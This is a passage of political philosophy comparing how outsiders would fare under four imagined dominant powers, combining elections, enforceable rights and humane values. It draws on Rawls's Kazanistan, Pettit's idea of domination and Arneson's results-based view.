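In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) argued that a society can behave well abroad without being a liberal democracy. He wrote that how peoples treat each other and how they treat their own members are "two different things". He imagined a Muslim country called Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold the highest offices, but rulers must consult representatives of every group and answer their objections. Kazanistan attacks nobody, and it secures a short list of human rights, including life, freedom from slavery, personal property and some religious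 liberty. Rawls called such societies *decent* and thought liberal democracies should accept them as equals.

Rawls applied the same standard to democracies. A liberal society that fights for wealth or empire becomes an *outlaw state*, his term for a state that won't follow reasonable rules between peoples. He called the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki very grave wrongs, because civilians in an outlaw state are not responsible for a war their leaders started. In Sagan and Valentino's experiment, many Americans who favoured bombing Iran thought such civilians were responsible. The great strength of the argument from rights is that it applies to every government, so torture and massacre are wrong even when elected leaders order them.

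The weakness is enforcement. Rawls expected well-ordered peoples to condemn an outlaw state publicly, deny it economic help and, in grave cases, use force. None of these measures would work against a dominant power, which would have to enforce the rules on itself.

Rawls knew that democracies break these rules. He mentioned the elected governments that the United States overthrew in Iran, Guatemala and Chile, and blamed monopolistic and oligarchic interests that acted without the public's knowledge. His guiding hypothesis was that democracies would do this less as they became more just, with public funding of elections, basic health care for everyone and limits on inequality. Caverley's theory suggests that more equal incomes could help, but would not discourage a war that costs almost nothing.

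Rawls also conceded that if history showed hierarchical governments to be nearly always oppressive, that would settle the case for liberal democracy. Christiano's *An Instrumental Argument for a Human Right to Democracy* (2011) comes close to claiming that history does show this. It uses empirical studies to argue that democracies normally protect the most urgent human rights, while non-democracies and partial democracies reliably fail to. If that is right, Kazanistan is unlikely to exist. But a government's record at home is better evidence that it will mistreat its own people than that it will attack its neighbours.

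### Values and secret decisions

Voters and judges can't watch every operation, so when an attack is secret or takes only minutes, the beliefs of the officials involved may be outsiders' only protection. Values can also lead a powerful state to make large sacrifices for people who can do nothing for it. In the late eighteenth century, hundreds of thousands of British people, most of whom couldn't vote, signed petitions against the slave trade. Parliament abolished the British trade in 1807, and the navy, then the strongest in the world, spent about 60 years stopping slave ships. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income a year and led to about 5,000 British deaths.

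But Britain's concern for foreigners was selective. During the same campaign, it went to war with China after Chinese officials destroyed British merchants' opium. Values can also change quickly. Americans have become much less approving of the atomic bombings since 1945, but one terrible attack could probably reverse much of that change within weeks. When a government stops caring about outsiders, they can sue it only if it also breaks a law.

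Rawls hoped that the values of liberal peoples would be more stable than this. He argued that their self-respect comes from their own free institutions, so they don't need the "intoxicating pride of ruling" over others. Rawls took this phrase from the French writer Raymond Aron, who distinguished peace by satisfaction from peace by power. People living beside a dominant power would find it hard to tell which kind they had, because an ambitious power that already got everything it asked for would leave them alone, just as a contented one would.

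### A kindly power that could do otherwise

Philip Pettit's republican theory implies that outsiders would have a complaint even against a dominant power with excellent values. Pettit defines freedom as the absence of *domination*, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if they never use it. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the slave can do as he likes only while the master allows it.

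Pettit applied this idea to states in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010). A weak country that avoids certain policies for fear of offending a strong one has lost some freedom, even if the strong one has never threatened it. His remedies include international bodies where states can argue on terms they all accept, and alliances among the weak.

On this view, elections, rights and values are not enough, even together, if the dominant power can withdraw its protection whenever it likes. Outsiders must also be able to contest its decisions. At a minimum, they must be able to find out about a decision, take objections to someone who has to answer them, and get the decision changed if the answer is inadequate.

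Under Kazanistan's system of consultation, dissenters are entitled to a reasoned reply and can object again if it doesn't satisfy them. A dominant power could give foreign peoples the same kind of hearing without giving them votes. But Kazanistan's rulers make the final decision, so foreigners with only this right could argue against a policy for years without changing it.

Pettit thinks only states that represent their people have a claim against domination. *The Domination of States*, a 2016 reply to Pettit, objects that a power which dominates an unrepresentative state also dominates its people, by taking away their basic power to decide how they are governed. The disagreement matters for Amodei's plan to weaken autocracies from the inside. On Pettit's view, a dictator could not object to the plan as domination of the state, but the reply implies that the dictator's subjects could, even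 if they hate the dictator.

### Whether only results matter

In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, Richard Arneson (2019) describes any political system as a tool and thinks the only question is which one produces the best results. He answers Pettit with the example of a troll who lives under a bridge. The troll could stop people crossing but is completely determined not to, and everybody knows it. By Pettit's definition, the troll dominates them. Yet they can look the troll in the eye without fear, which is Pettit's own test of whether someone is free. If a troll-like government were the only way to stop citizens from bullying each other, Arneson thinks republicans themselves should choose it.

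In Arneson's example everyone knows that the troll is harmless, but outsiders couldn't know this about a dominant power that similarly claimed to keep weaker states from attacking each other. A foreign minister who is 95 percent sure of the power's goodwill may still keep quiet about a harmful policy, because being wrong could mean the end of the country. The power would then go on making a mistake that nobody dared to mention. That is a bad result, so someone who cares only about results also has a reason to make it safe for outsiders to object.

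Arneson judges results impartially, so a foreigner's life counts as much as a citizen's. In *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (2004), he also denies that anyone has a right to political power simply by birth. That challenges a dominant power's voters, most of whom would have acquired their say over people in other countries by being born in that one.

But the same reasoning can justify forcing policies on outsiders. Arneson imagines great powers agreeing on a climate treaty that suits them and using military superiority to impose it on everyone else. He calls the outcome manifestly unfair but thinks it could still be better than no agreement. He doubts that voters in democracies would willingly make the necessary sacrifices for future generations and poor people abroad. He still supports democracy because he expects it to produce better results than today's realistic alternatives.

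### Four imagined dominant powers

Real democracies usually have some mixture of fair elections, legal rights and humane values, which makes it hard to see how much each one matters. The four powers below have different combinations of the three.

| Dominant power | How outsiders would probably fare | How long that might last | Complaint they would still have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections, but no rights for outsiders | Well in calm times, badly when harming them is cheap, secret or popular | Until the next election or the next scare | They have no vote and no legal claim |
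| No elections, but enforceable rights for everyone | Safe from killing and torture, with little influence over anything else | As long as the rulers obey judges | Other people chose the rules and the rulers |
| A benevolent, unchecked elite | Perhaps best of all at first | Perhaps a few changes of leadership | They depend entirely on the elite's goodwill |
| Elections and rights, but an indifferent public | Fairly safe from clear abuses, but neglected | Probably longest | Nobody has to listen unless they can sue |

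**Elections without rights.** Arneson describes a society much like mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland, where a permanent Protestant majority subordinates Catholics through laws it passes democratically. The Catholics can still vote, speak and organise. People outside a dominant power couldn't vote in its elections, so the majority would have even less reason to think about them. Most citizens wouldn't want to hurt anyone, so outsiders might live undisturbed for years, until a terrorist attack made voters want revenge. American law on foreigners abroad is fairly close to this case, with exceptions such as the ban on cruel treatment of prisoners.

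**Rights without elections.** Arneson also imagines a single party that rules without elections but protects free speech, freedom of conscience and freedom from arbitrary arrest. If such a party extended its protection to everyone in the world, outsiders would be much safer than under the first power. But it is hard to explain why the rulers would obey a judge who ruled against them. Arneson admits that a party with a weak hold on power might need severe repression to keep it. He thinks the party should then give up power, but nobody could force it to.

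Hong Kong is a partial example. For most of British rule, it had fairly independent courts and a governor its people hadn't elected. The governor answered to an elected government in London, which generally wanted the courts to work. Britain handed Hong Kong back to China in 1997, and in 2020 Beijing imposed a security law that lets the city's leader choose which judges may hear national security cases. A dominant power would have no higher government to make it respect its courts, so the protection they offer would depend on soldiers, officials or AI systems siding with the judges.

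The third power, ruled by a benevolent elite, could do the most good. It could send food to a famine or stop a genocide without waiting for a vote, and no opposition party could campaign against the cost. If it respected human rights, Rawls would call it a *benevolent absolutism*. He thought such a state had a right to defend itself but did not count it as well-ordered, because its people had no meaningful part in political decisions.

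The main danger is succession. If each change of leadership has a 10 percent chance of bringing in cruel leaders, who then choose successors like themselves, the chance that the leaders are still benevolent falls below half after seven changes. Over 20 changes, cruel leaders would hold power for an average of about 12 of the 20 terms.

Suppose that an elected government has a 20 percent chance of being cruel after every election, whatever the last government was like. It would be cruel for about four terms in 20, although it was twice as likely as the alternative to be cruel in the first. The numbers are invented, and real elections don't give outsiders a fresh start each time. But someone who cares only about results could reasonably prefer the elected government because it can recover from a cruel term. Arneson's troll avoids this problem only because the example gives it no successor.

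**Elections and rights with an indifferent public.** Judges can sometimes protect foreigners without public sympathy, as they did when they gave Guantánamo prisoners a hearing. Under the fourth power, outsiders who knew what had happened and could find a lawyer would have a reasonable chance in court. Many others would never learn who had harmed them, and no campaigners in the powerful country would investigate for them. Few voters would object if legislators narrowed outsiders' rights after an attack, so constitutional rights would be much safer than rights in an ordinary law. Even secure rights against killing and torture wouldn't oblige the power to share its medicines, or to consider foreign farmers before it diverted a river.

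### What the comparison favours

Outsiders would probably be safest in the long run under the fourth power, because rulers who wanted to remove their protection would have to overcome judges and might lose office before they succeeded. The first power also holds elections, and its voters may care more about outsiders, so the fourth power differs mainly in the rights it gives them. For outsiders, then, the largest moral difference is probably in rights they can enforce. Elections help mostly by making it harder for a ruler to abolish the courts. Values determine whether a country grants outsiders such rights at all, and whether anyone defends those rights when they become inconvenient.

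Someone who puts more weight on emergencies could still prefer the third power. If a pandemic or a war threatened to kill a billion people in the next year, a quick and kind elite might save more of them than a government that had to persuade an indifferent public. But the elite would also have to be competent, and people would have to give it power before knowing whether it would ever give that power back.

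Pettit's objection applies to all four powers, though not equally. A court that foreigners can use gives them some way to contest what is done to them, which the first and third powers don't offer. But a dominant power could close that court, and outsiders would be too weak to stop it. A consistent republican would therefore try to prevent any state from becoming dominant, for example by helping weaker states to combine, and would choose among these four only if that failed.
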